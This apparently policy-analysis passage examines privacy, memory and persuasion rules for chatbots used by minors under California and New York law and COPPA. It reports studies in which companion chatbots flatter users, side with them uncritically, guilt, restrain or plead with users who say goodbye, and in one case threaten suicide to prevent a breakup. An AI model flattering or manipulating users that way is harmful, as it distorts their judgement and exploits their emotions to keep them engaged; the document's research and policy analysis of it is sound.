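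Parents rarely use optional controls either. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the head of the messaging company Snap, told US senators that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky draw the same lesson from social media, that parental controls do not help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

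The homework company has 20,000 students. If 2% of families change the setting that lets it train models on students' chats, it can train on the chats of 19,600 students when the default is "on" and 400 when the default is "off". Families may take more interest in chatbots than in Snapchat, but the default would still matter unless they took far more.

Testifying for the APA, Prinstein (2025) also told the Senate subcommittee that most adolescents cannot give meaningful consent to "vast and opaque data collection practices" because they cannot grasp how a company might store everything they confide and build a lasting psychological profile from it. In a paper on social media, the American Psychological Association (2024) similarly pointed to young people's "relatively poor appreciation for long-term consequences".

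Opacity also prevents adults from giving informed consent, so part of this argument applies at any age. The argument is also a problem for the APA's own remedy, which is private defaults with a "conscious and informed opt-in" for any sharing. If a 14-year-old cannot give informed consent, her opting in is no better evidence of consent than her failing to opt out. California's SB 1119 solves this for some settings by letting a parent decide. An older teenager can probably decide a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot should keep using short paragraphs.

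### Collecting, keeping and sharing data

The protective default is to collect only the data necessary for the conversation, which usually excludes contact lists, precise location and fitness-watch readings. *Testimony of DCCA H.B. 1782* (2026), from Hawaii's consumer affairs department, describes this principle as data minimisation and also applies it to use and retention. Collecting less data makes the chatbot's help less personal. For example, without access to sleep data, it can give only general advice to a student who is always tired.

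Data minimisation works less well for a chatbot than for a form, because the user decides what to type. A girl asking for help with a biology essay may mention that she is pregnant. Health-care privacy laws do not cover wellness apps (American Psychological Association, 2025), so what she tells an app may have less protection than what she tells her doctor.

A protective default would delete conversations after a short fixed period, perhaps 30 days, or sooner if the user asks. But a student revising in June would then lose her notes from March. Investigators would also lose evidence when a chatbot has given dangerous advice, which is why California requires operators to preserve some records.

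Using conversations for training has longer-lasting effects, because training adjusts the model's internal numbers and deleting a conversation afterwards does not undo the adjustment. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The protective default is to leave minors' conversations out of training. In *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, Nguyen, Meyer and Levine go further and list a ban on monetising minors' data, including for AI training, among the options for lawmakers.

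Leaving minors' conversations out of training data may make a model worse at understanding teenagers, including the slang they use for self-harm. The APA panel wanted systems for young people to be trained on age-appropriate data. An operator could do this and still protect privacy by using a smaller set of conversations that teenagers and their parents have agreed to share for research, with names and other identifying details removed.

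California's law does not mention training. It lets operators use a child's personal information only where necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to meet legal obligations. A company might argue that training maintains the service, but it would have to explain why it needed that particular child's messages. New York's law does not list training among its banned features either, but its penalties can apply to trained models. The Associated Press lists destroying data as one of the penalties, and the text published by the New York State Senate extends this to "any algorithm trained in such data" when the operator obtained the data unlawfully.

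Operators should never sell minors' data, and no setting should allow it. California bans such sales from July 2027 and separately restricts using chats to target advertisements. The cost falls mainly on the operator, which loses revenue and may charge users more. Prinstein warned that shared data could affect a young person's later chances in education, employment or insurance. He cited no case of this happening to a chatbot user, but such a case would be hard to detect because a rejected applicant seldom learns what an insurer knew.

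The homework company rents its model, so it can't avoid sending every message to the developer's computers. Its contract with the developer can forbid training on the messages or keeping them longer than needed to answer them.

The company must also decide who may read the conversations. A protective default lets only trained reviewers read them, and only when a filter flags possible danger. Teachers would then lose a useful way to see where students struggle. A report that 12 students in a class made mistakes with fractions would give teachers most of that information without showing anyone's messages.

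### What the chatbot may remember

Persistent memory can save a student from telling the chatbot every evening which exam she is taking. It can also make the chatbot seem more like a friend, and the chatbot may bring up something she confided earlier when she doesn't expect it. The protective default is to start each conversation without memory of earlier ones, but then she has to repeat herself, and the software may miss a decline that shows only over several weeks.

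California's default from July 2027 is close to this. Under SB 1119, in the text published by GovBuddy, only a parent with a linked account can turn persistent memory on. A teenager with no linked parent cannot have it, even if that is because no parent is willing to set up an account.

The law's definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary to ensure the child's safety, identify the user, maintain the device's configuration or enable preferences, including educational settings. The homework chatbot could therefore keep a setting for short, numbered steps without keeping the conversation in which the student explained that she has dyslexia.

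From age 16, an operator may store a minor's conversations so the minor can reopen them, provided it does not use them to build a lasting profile. It also appears able to provide persistent memory by default if it adds effective guardrails. These might stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier exchanges on high-risk topics, or limit the length of conversations. The law expressly permits stored conversations only from age 16, so it is unclear whether a 14-year-old may reopen a chat about algebra from the day before. An operator could argue that she is continuing the same conversation, not starting a new one.

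New York's law restricts chatbot memory for minors by subject. It prohibits features that use information about the user's physical or mental health or well-being, or "matters personal to the user", if the chatbot acquired it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The ban probably does not cover a student's progress in algebra. The law does not define "matters personal" or "session", and parents cannot waive the rule.

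A 17-year-old might spend a week on a university application essay about her grandmother's death. In California, she can reopen the same conversation each evening. In New York, a rule meant to stop false intimacy would make this ordinary writing task more awkward, because the chatbot would be using a personal matter from the day before. She could supply the information again by pasting in her draft.

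### Suicidal thoughts on Monday, an ambiguous question on Tuesday

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been having suicidal thoughts. The chatbot gives her a crisis line number and encourages her to tell someone she trusts. On Tuesday, she opens a new conversation and asks for help writing a goodbye message to her friends. She may be changing schools, but given Monday's conversation, the request could also be a warning sign.

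| Law and setting | What the chatbot may use from Monday |
|---|---|
| California, under 16, memory off | Information needed for her safety, such as a note that she disclosed suicidal thoughts |
| California, 16 or 17, memory on | The same safety information, with guardrails on how ordinary memory handles high-risk topics |
| New York | Apparently nothing, unless she mentions it again |

A California operator's software could attach the safety note to Tuesday's request and lower the threshold for a crisis response. The chatbot might then ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide before it helps with the message. The exception does not justify keeping the rest of what she said on Monday, such as her complaint about her sister, unless it bears on the danger. The law permits this use of safety information but does not expressly require it, so another operator could treat Tuesday's request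 as new.

New York's memory clause has no safety exception. Monday's disclosure concerns mental health, is 19 hours old and comes from a previous session. If she had written at eleven at night and returned at seven the next morning, the chatbot could have used the disclosure only if she continued the same session.

The same New York law bans output that facilitates suicide. An operator that follows the memory clause could unknowingly help a user write a suicide note. If it uses Monday's disclosure to prevent this, it risks breaking the memory clause. The operator could argue that an alert to a human reviewer is not part of the chatbot's interaction with the user, but that argument is weaker if Monday's information changes Tuesday's reply. Rules from the state's attorney general might clarify the point, though a rule that contradicted the statute could be challenged.

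In both states, a chatbot can reduce the problem by asking anyone who requests a goodbye message a neutral question, such as "Are you moving away, or is something else happening?" If a user says she wants to die, the chatbot can start the crisis response based on that answer. If she hides it and says she is moving, only her earlier disclosure would reveal the risk. This is a strong reason for New York to add a narrow safety exception that lets an operator use the fact of the disclosure without restoring the rest of the chatbot's memory.

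It is unclear how far operators already rely on such history. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers received parental alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute took this as a sign that alerts depend on accumulated history, and considered it a fault because a single explicit message should be enough. Operators should respond to a clear message without needing past information, which is most useful when a message is ambiguous.

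#### The three-year record

California also requires operators to keep some conversations that other privacy rules would encourage them to delete. If an operator has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must preserve the conversations that indicate the risk for at least three years. It must do the same if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot. It may not delete the child's account while the account is linked to a preserved record.

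Monday's disclosure might not trigger this duty, because the operator could judge that the girl was in distress but not in imminent danger. Even if the danger were imminent, the law lets the operator connect her to a crisis helpline instead of notifying a parent. The preservation duty refers only to notice, so under a literal reading, an operator that chose the helpline might not have to keep the record.

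Preservation helps bereaved families and investigators, who otherwise depend on whatever the company has kept. But it creates an archive of some of the most sensitive messages teenagers write, and those who have recovered cannot have theirs erased on request. The operator can limit the harm by storing these records separately, encrypting them and denying the chatbot access to them. This would fit New York's memory clause, which restricts the use of old information but not its storage. The operator should tell users about the exception before they press "delete".

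### COPPA and its age limit

The main US children's privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), protects children only until they turn 13. It covers commercial online services that are aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know they are collecting such a child's personal information. Operators must generally notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before collecting this information. Parents can review it, have it deleted and refuse further collection.

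A company whose terms bar children under 13 from its general-purpose chatbot may have few duties under COPPA until it learns that a particular user is under 13. Large numbers of 9- to 12-year-olds use chatbots anyway. COPPA stops protecting children when they turn 13, although they don't suddenly understand data any better at that age. It therefore doesn't cover the homework company, whose youngest students are 13.

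The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, finalised changes to its rule in January 2025 and gave operators until April 2026 to comply with most of them. Operators now need separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. A company that uses the information to train its own model does not need this separate consent, although its general duties on notice and consent still apply.

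The revised rule also adds biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates, to the definition of personal information. It prohibits operators from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires a written policy stating why they keep it and when they will delete it. Levine (2025), in Senate testimony, cited an earlier case, from 2023, in which the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and undermining parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case.

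### Current defaults for teenage accounts

ChatGPT's teenage accounts start with several settings on that privacy advocates want off. The table compares the settings described in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, which covers accounts linked to a parent, with the two state laws. It assumes both laws cover ChatGPT, which is less certain in California because that law applies only to companion chatbots.

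| Setting | ChatGPT default | California from July 2027 | New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the teenager's chats | On | No express rule; use must be necessary for a permitted purpose | No express rule |
| Saved memories | On where available | Off for under-16s; may start on from 16 with guardrails | No use of older health or personal matters |
| Connecting health data | Available by default in some places; the teenager chooses the sources | Limits on use and sharing; no separate default | Limits on later use |
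| Parents reading chats | Not available | Not required as a feature | No express rule |

OpenAI's account of the training default has varied. An earlier version of its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed training as off. The French news site 24matins reported on 8 September 2026 that training and memory were both on, which matches the current page. Parents should check the settings in the account itself. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it described turning off memory and opting out of training as choices for families. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, turned content protections on by default, but OpenAI announced no equivalent change for memory. The Youth AI Safety Institute rates the product "High risk" on responsible use of data.

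Other large companies had chosen differently by 2025. Google kept Gemini's activity-saving setting off by default for users under 18, and Microsoft did not train its models on Copilot conversations from signed-in users under 18. Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be adults, so it had no default for teenagers. These policies change often, but they show that a major chatbot can operate without training on teenagers' conversations by default.

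### Privacy from parents

Parents can control a chatbot's settings without reading what their child writes. With linked ChatGPT accounts, for example, a parent can turn off memory or stop the child's conversations from being used for training, but cannot read them. OpenAI (2025) said in an October document on user safety that even when it alerts a parent to possible serious self-harm, it shares only the information needed to protect the teenager.

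Some teenagers need this separation for their safety. A 16-year-old who asks how to tell his parents that he is gay may have good reason to fear their finding out before he is ready. A 14-year-old may ask whether it is normal for her stepfather to lock her in her room. If the product sends her stepfather a transcript, the person harming her learns that she has sought help, and she may not ask again. The *JAMA Pediatrics* survey found that many young people who ask a chatbot about mental health have told nobody else. Full parental access could close off the only place they have raised the problem.

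Memory can reveal such secrets even without parental controls. If a family shares a tablet, a chatbot might ask the next person about coming out. Anyone who borrows an unlocked phone may be able to read the list of saved memories. Turning memory off by default reduces this risk, but the conversation history may still be visible, so teenagers also need an easy way to delete individual chats.

Parents have a reasonable claim to know more about a younger child's chatbot use. COPPA gives a parent the right to review information collected from a 12-year-old, which can include what the child typed. Some parents whose child died have also said they learned about the conversations only afterwards. But a parent who needs to know that a child is in danger does not usually need to read every message from the previous six months. A 17-year-old also has a stronger claim to privacy than a 12-year-old.

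California's law leaves the question partly open. Operators must tell teenagers with linked accounts that a parent may receive a safety notice, but they need not notify a parent of an imminent threat if doing so risks serious harm to the child. A separate clause preserves parents' ability to request a child's personal information under the state's general privacy law. That clause has no exception of its own for abuse, so an abusive parent could request a saved record in which a girl describes that parent's violence. Operators should check for that risk before releasing any information.

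A fair way to end parental control is difficult to design. Either side can unlink ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does it. The notice could provoke a controlling parent, but without it a 13-year-old could secretly remove every limit. Unlinking would matter less under California's rules, because the default settings stay locked when no parent account is linked, so the teenager would keep the memory protections. On ChatGPT, unlinking can loosen those protections. For instance, if a parent had turned off the health-data feature, it becomes available again.

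## Restraining flattery, pressure to stay and advertising

A chatbot can still flatter a user or ask her to stay when its memory is turned off. A chatbot and its operator can persuade a minor in four ways. The chatbot can flatter her, make her feel guilty for leaving or ask her to come back. The product can encourage more use through notifications, daily rewards and a chat that never ends. The company can sell her things, such as virtual gifts or other firms' goods. The conversation can also change what she believes, for instance by convincing her that a quarrel was entirely her friend's fault.

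Each of these practices needs its own safeguard. Retraining the model might remove the flattery but wouldn't stop nightly notifications, and turning off notifications wouldn't stop a character from begging a 14-year-old not to log off.

### How training and business targets reward persuasion

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites earlier work that traces it at least partly to preference data that reward agreeable answers. To produce these data, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more replies of the preferred kind. For example, a boy might ask whether to quit the swimming team after a row with his coach. One reply says the coach was out of line, and the other asks what the coach was angry about. If 60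 out of 100 people choose the first, training pushes the model towards taking the user's side, although nobody has checked whether the coach was at fault.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that training on users' positive feedback after launch can make chatbots more sycophantic. They add that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it keeps people using the product.

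Business targets can produce pressure to stay in a similar way. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most earn more when people stay longer. An operator might give half its users a plain goodbye and the other half a goodbye that includes a reason to stay, then keep whichever leads to longer sessions. After many such tests, the chatbot could end up pressuring children to stay even though no designer set out to manipulate them. An operator can remove that incentive by leaving time spent out of its targets for minors' accounts, but the model might still imitate clingy characters from the fiction in its training data.

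### What companion apps write when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four pairs of messages, and the researchers then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

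On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

These rates apply only to conversations in which the user says goodbye. In three other sets of chats the researchers checked, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell. If users of the five apps said goodbye as often, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations on those apps would contain a manipulative reply to a farewell. Heavy users would probably see more of these replies, because people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

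The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The table shows the results and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies from real apps.

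| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time in chat | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restrains the user (grabs an arm, in role-play) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
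| Presses for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Objects that it is too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. The hint worked best, producing about 16 times as many messages, although the figure in the paper's abstract is up to 14 times. The gain was small, less than a minute and a half of extra chat, but it could add up for a teenager who says goodbye at midnight every night and then stays for three more messages.

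Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, 43% answered politely, and one reassured the program that it had "been more than enough".

Market pressure may not solve the problem, as the last column of the table shows. Users disliked being grabbed or told that the companion needed them, so companies have a reason to remove those replies. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not make them more likely to quit. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, it worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

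It is unclear how much of this companies intended. "You're leaving already?" was more than twice as common in the apps as the hint, which should have been the most common tactic if companies had tuned goodbyes purely for extra time. Some of the clinginess may come from the characters' descriptions or from the model's imitation of human drama, but the operator can stop it whatever the cause.

All the participants in these experiments were adults, with an average age in the forties. Minors might be more susceptible, as the APA panel's concern about trust in artificial characters suggests, or they might find a needy program funny and close it. The closest evidence on young people is *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), an interview study of 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chats.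 The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited people online, partly by approaching those who had posted about their companions, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these behaviors are.

"Relationship-based deceptive patterns" are designs that exploit the human impulse to care for a relationship and benefit the product at the user's expense. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop that can follow. A chatbot acts as if it has a stake in the relationship, the user comes to rely on it emotionally, and that reliance brings the user back.

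An operator can set a fixed rule for goodbyes. When a minor says she is leaving, the chatbot should answer with a short farewell that contains no question, new topic or hint of disappointment. An output filter can enforce this more easily than a general ban on manipulation, because it only has to check replies to goodbyes. The one exception is a goodbye that suggests suicide risk, which should trigger the crisis response instead.

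### Games, notifications and advertisements around the chat

A dark pattern is an interface design that benefits its designer at users' expense by steering or misleading them. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for dark patterns in Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. A researcher followed a script in each app, first without paying and then with a subscription. The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to record any notifications.

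They found substantial dark patterns in all five apps. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat, and showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters when the user closed the chat. Linky set new tasks every day and had a game centre with slot machines. It also sent messages from strangers who might have been people or AI characters, which gave the user a reason to come back and find out which they were.

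The study recorded what the apps contained but did not measure how much longer anyone stayed or how much they spent. It covered only companion apps, so it provides little evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini, which many more minors use. Many of these features do not depend on what the model writes, so an operator can remove a slot machine or a daily task from minors' accounts without retraining the model.

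Rewards are harder to judge in an educational product. A badge for finishing a set of algebra problems recognizes completed work, while a bonus for opening the app 30 days in a row rewards attendance, and a student who is ill on day 29 loses it. For the homework company with 20,000 students, a sensible default would be to reward completed work and give nothing for consecutive days or time spent.

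### What sycophancy does to people's judgement

The best-known experiments on sycophancy concern personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which the writer asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

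In the most realistic of three experiments in a 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger, up to 62% and 28%, when people read about an invented conflict. One possible reason, according to the preprint, is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

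Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect, and neither did making it sound more like a machine. An operator therefore has to change how readily the chatbot takes the user's side, because a label or a more machine-like tone will not solve the problem.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Afterwards, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so turning memory off would not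 have prevented this difference.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. In the study, 1,500 people made choices such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without advice from a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. A version prompted to be more sycophantic had a smaller benefit, but still did not leave people further apart than having no chatbot did.

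These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no advice at all, and it seems to have helped because it still supplied useful facts and some counterarguments. Cheng and colleagues compared one with a chatbot that was more willing to disagree. A sycophantic chatbot's advice can be better than none but worse than advice from an honest source. The second comparison is more relevant to an operator that has already decided to offer a chatbot. The tasks also differ, because a quarrel with a friend, unlike dividing an investment, involves another person whom the chatbot never hears from.

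Sycophancy is more dangerous for people who are losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The logs came from conversations that had already gone wrong, so that figure would greatly overestimate the rate in ordinary use. By contrast, many of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found routine praise merely irritating and wanted the chatbot to answer the question.

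None of these sycophancy experiments reports results for minors, and the average age in the *Science* study was 38. The closest experiment with young adolescents appears to be Kim and colleagues' study of conversational style, which did not measure whether praise changed participants' beliefs. A 13-year-old has had less practice than a 38-year-old at discounting flattery, which is a reason for caution, though nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

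### What California and New York restrict

The table sets out the two states' rules on persuasion, again from the texts that GovBuddy and the New York State Senate published.

| Form of persuasion | California from July 2027 | New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Bars praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" | Bars "flattery or sycophancy" |
| Pressure to stay | Bars discouraging breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently | Bars emotional appeals, and output that puts engagement above safety guardrails |
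| Notifications | Push notifications off by default | No rule |
| Time | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | No rule |
| Purchases | Bars requests for gifts or spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | No separate rule, but such a plea would probably be an emotional appeal |
| Advertising | Bars targeting based on what the child reveals in chats, with an exception for interest in products | No rule |

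California's clause on flattery covers praise but does not mention agreement. A reply such as "You had every right to ignore her messages" contains no obvious praise, yet replies of this kind made people less willing to apologise in the *Science* experiments. New York's word "sycophancy" covers such replies more clearly. However, New York sets no threshold, so a tutoring chatbot that calls an average essay "great" might break the law.

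Neither California's law nor New York's clearly covers the chatbot reply that is most effective at keeping users from leaving, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." A California court might decide that this reply discourages a break because it delays one. New York's law covers emotional appeals, and the reply is hardly one. Operators should block it without waiting for a ruling.

California's law also leaves gaps outside the chat itself. It turns off push notifications but doesn't mention emails, which could carry the same message. It bans dark patterns, such as a screen that nudges parents to lift the time limit, only in the features and controls that the law itself requires. That clause would not cover a slot machine elsewhere in the app, although the operator might have to deal with it after its risk assessment. According to ITIF, a Colorado law directly prohibits giving points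 or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement.

#### Three sessions of 50 minutes

As with memory, only a parent with a linked account can change California's limits of one hour a session and two hours a day. If a 15-year-old planned three 50-minute sessions in one day, the daily limit would end the third after 20 minutes, even though each session was planned to last less than an hour.

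The law does not specify how long a break must last before a new session begins. If closing the app ends a session, a child can chat for an hour, close and reopen the app, and chat for another hour. To make the limit interrupt a long evening of chatting, an operator could require a 15-minute break between sessions.

The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots that one operator controls, so a user can get around it by switching to another company's chatbot but not by switching characters in the same app. A teenager who uses apps from three companies could chat for six hours a day without exceeding any company's limit. Only a device-wide control, such as a phone's screen-time settings, could count the total, and it would miss time spent on other devices.

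A hard stop can also come at a bad moment, such as when the 15-year-old is describing a fight at home as her 20 minutes run out. Warnings ten and two minutes before the limit would let her finish, and crisis help should stay available afterward. None of the experiments in this section tested a time limit, and the law gives no reason for setting its limit at two hours.

#### What an advertiser may use

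California allows chatbots to show children advertisements but restricts how operators target them. Operators may not use a child's activity across other businesses' websites and services, or personal information in the child's chats. They may use the child's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses in the current session. They must label the advertisements and may not use this information to build a profile.

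If a girl asks which running shoes are good for wide feet, the operator may show her a labelled advertisement for running shoes. If she says she hates how she looks, she has expressed no interest in a product, so an advertisement for diet pills would be unlawful. The case is less clear if she asks how to get rid of spots, because she hasn't asked for a product but a company could argue that she has shown an interest in one.

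### Measuring praise without making the chatbot cold

A law against disproportionate praise is useful only if someone can tell when praise is disproportionate. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), one of several approaches researchers have tried, asks people to rate a chatbot for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, which suggests that people can recognise the behaviour, at least when it is strong.

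Cheng and colleagues use an action endorsement rate, which is the number of replies that affirm the user's action divided by the number that either affirm or criticise it. If a chatbot affirms 300 actions, criticises 200 and takes no side on 500, its rate is 300 ÷ 500, or 60%. The rate leaves out neutral replies, so a chatbot that takes no side on 990 actions and affirms ten would have a rate of 100%. A developer should therefore also report the number of neutral replies.

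Another way to test for sycophancy is to ask a chatbot the same question twice, with the user first saying "I'm thinking of quitting the team" and then "I'm thinking of staying on." An even-handed adviser would raise much the same arguments both times. Conlon and Schwardmann ran this test with 30 decisions and 102 models, and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. In their main experiment, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported what the user was already leaning towards.

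A developer can check whether a chatbot gives better schoolwork more praise. Teachers grade a set of essays as weak, average or strong, the chatbot comments on each, and other raters score how much praise each comment contains on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores below are invented to show three possible results.

| Chatbot | Weak essays | Average essays | Strong essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
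| Overcorrected | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Proportionate | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

The flattering chatbot praises everything, so a student learns nothing from its praise. The overcorrected chatbot's comments are just as uninformative, and it gives no credit to a student who has written her best essay of the year. A developer who looked only at average praise might still consider the drop from 6.4 to 1.9 a success.

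A chatbot that overcorrects for flattery can also become cold or refuse to encourage. Suppose a boy whose maths mark has risen from 40% to 62% asks whether that is good. "You're a genius!" is flattery, while "62% is below the class average" is accurate but discouraging. A better reply would be "You're up 22 points, and you got every fractions question right. You're still losing marks on ratios." Developers can test for overcorrection by including cases where encouragement is deserved and counting how often the chatbot withholds it.

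In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, one chatbot questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. People found it less understanding and less helpful than the sycophantic chatbot, and they felt worse after talking to it. That could be enough to make a lonely teenager end a conversation in which she was about to ask for help. The neutral chatbot is a better model for a default. It had the same instructions on tone as the other two and differed only in how it responded to users' opinions, which suggests that a developer can make a chatbot agree less while keeping it warm.

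### ITIF's objections

ITIF opposes government time limits and bans on targeted advertising, and it objects to what it calls "scapegoating" sycophancy. It accepts that some designs, including random prizes and rewards for daily logins, exploit children, but it would rather companies give parents controls over them than legislators ban them.

ITIF argues that fixed time limits undermine parents, require more age checks and may violate the First Amendment because they restrict access to speech. It also points out that children can open second accounts or borrow a parent's. That is true, and switching to another company's chatbot is even easier. The argument about parents is weaker against California's law, because a parent with a linked account can raise, lower or remove the limits. It is stronger for a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account, since she can't change a limit that nobody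 in her family chose. The courts would have to decide the free speech question.

ITIF compares reminders to take a break with a streaming service's "Are you still watching?" prompt, and says that chatbot companies should be equally free to decide whether to show them. But a chatbot, unlike a film, can ask a user why she is leaving, and the farewell experiments are a reason to treat chatbots differently. A ban on manipulative goodbyes would address that concern more directly than a two-hour limit.

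ITIF argues that advertising pays for free services, which matter most to poorer families, and that advertisers buy access to an audience without seeing anyone's data. These are good arguments against banning all advertising in chatbots, as one bill in Congress would, but they don't address the concern behind California's narrower rule. Without telling the advertiser anything about a girl, an operator could still choose an advertisement based on her unhappiness about her body, using what she had confided to put pressure on her.

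ITIF would instead require companies to disclose paid content. Companies should do so, but the same report says that most users ignore warning labels and that children don't always understand disclosures. Users are likely to ignore or misunderstand labels on advertisements too.

ITIF says that users prefer sycophancy, that the word is too vague for a law, and that removing the behaviour would defeat the purpose for which many people use chatbots. For the first point it cites the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, who conclude nearly the opposite, arguing that this preference gives companies little reason to fix a harmful behaviour. People's enjoyment of something is weak evidence that it is good for them, especially when they are 13.

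The preference for sycophantic chatbots also has limits. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, only 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Their study supports ITIF's position better than the study ITIF cites, because it suggests that ordinary levels of sycophancy do little harm to many decisions and that companies have no commercial reason to increase them.

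The complaint about vagueness is stronger against New York's bill than California's. ITIF quotes earlier drafts of both, and California has since replaced "excessively sycophantic" with praise that is disproportionate to the context, which a developer can test. New York's earlier draft covered outputs that "prioritize" flattery or sycophancy, while print B more broadly covers any that "engage in" it. The New York text sets no threshold that operators can rely on. ITIF worries that some users might find even "please" and "thank you" sycophantic, though a sensible regulator would not.

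ITIF also cites research by Anthropic in which only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. At that rate, a teenager who asks for advice 20 times a day would get nearly two sycophantic answers daily, and the harm would depend on which answers were sycophantic.

Instead of a ban, ITIF suggests letting parents set the level of sycophancy. Some young people want to control it themselves. *Designing Safer AI Chatbots*, Hayes's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, draws on an assembly of Canadians aged 17 to 23 who asked for controls over how responsive and conversational a chatbot is. Such controls would suit students who find praise annoying but do less for those who enjoy it, because they could turn it up. An operator could let minors choose the tone, from brisk to cheerful, but not how readily the chatbot disagrees with them.

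## Responding to a crisis and involving parents and professionals

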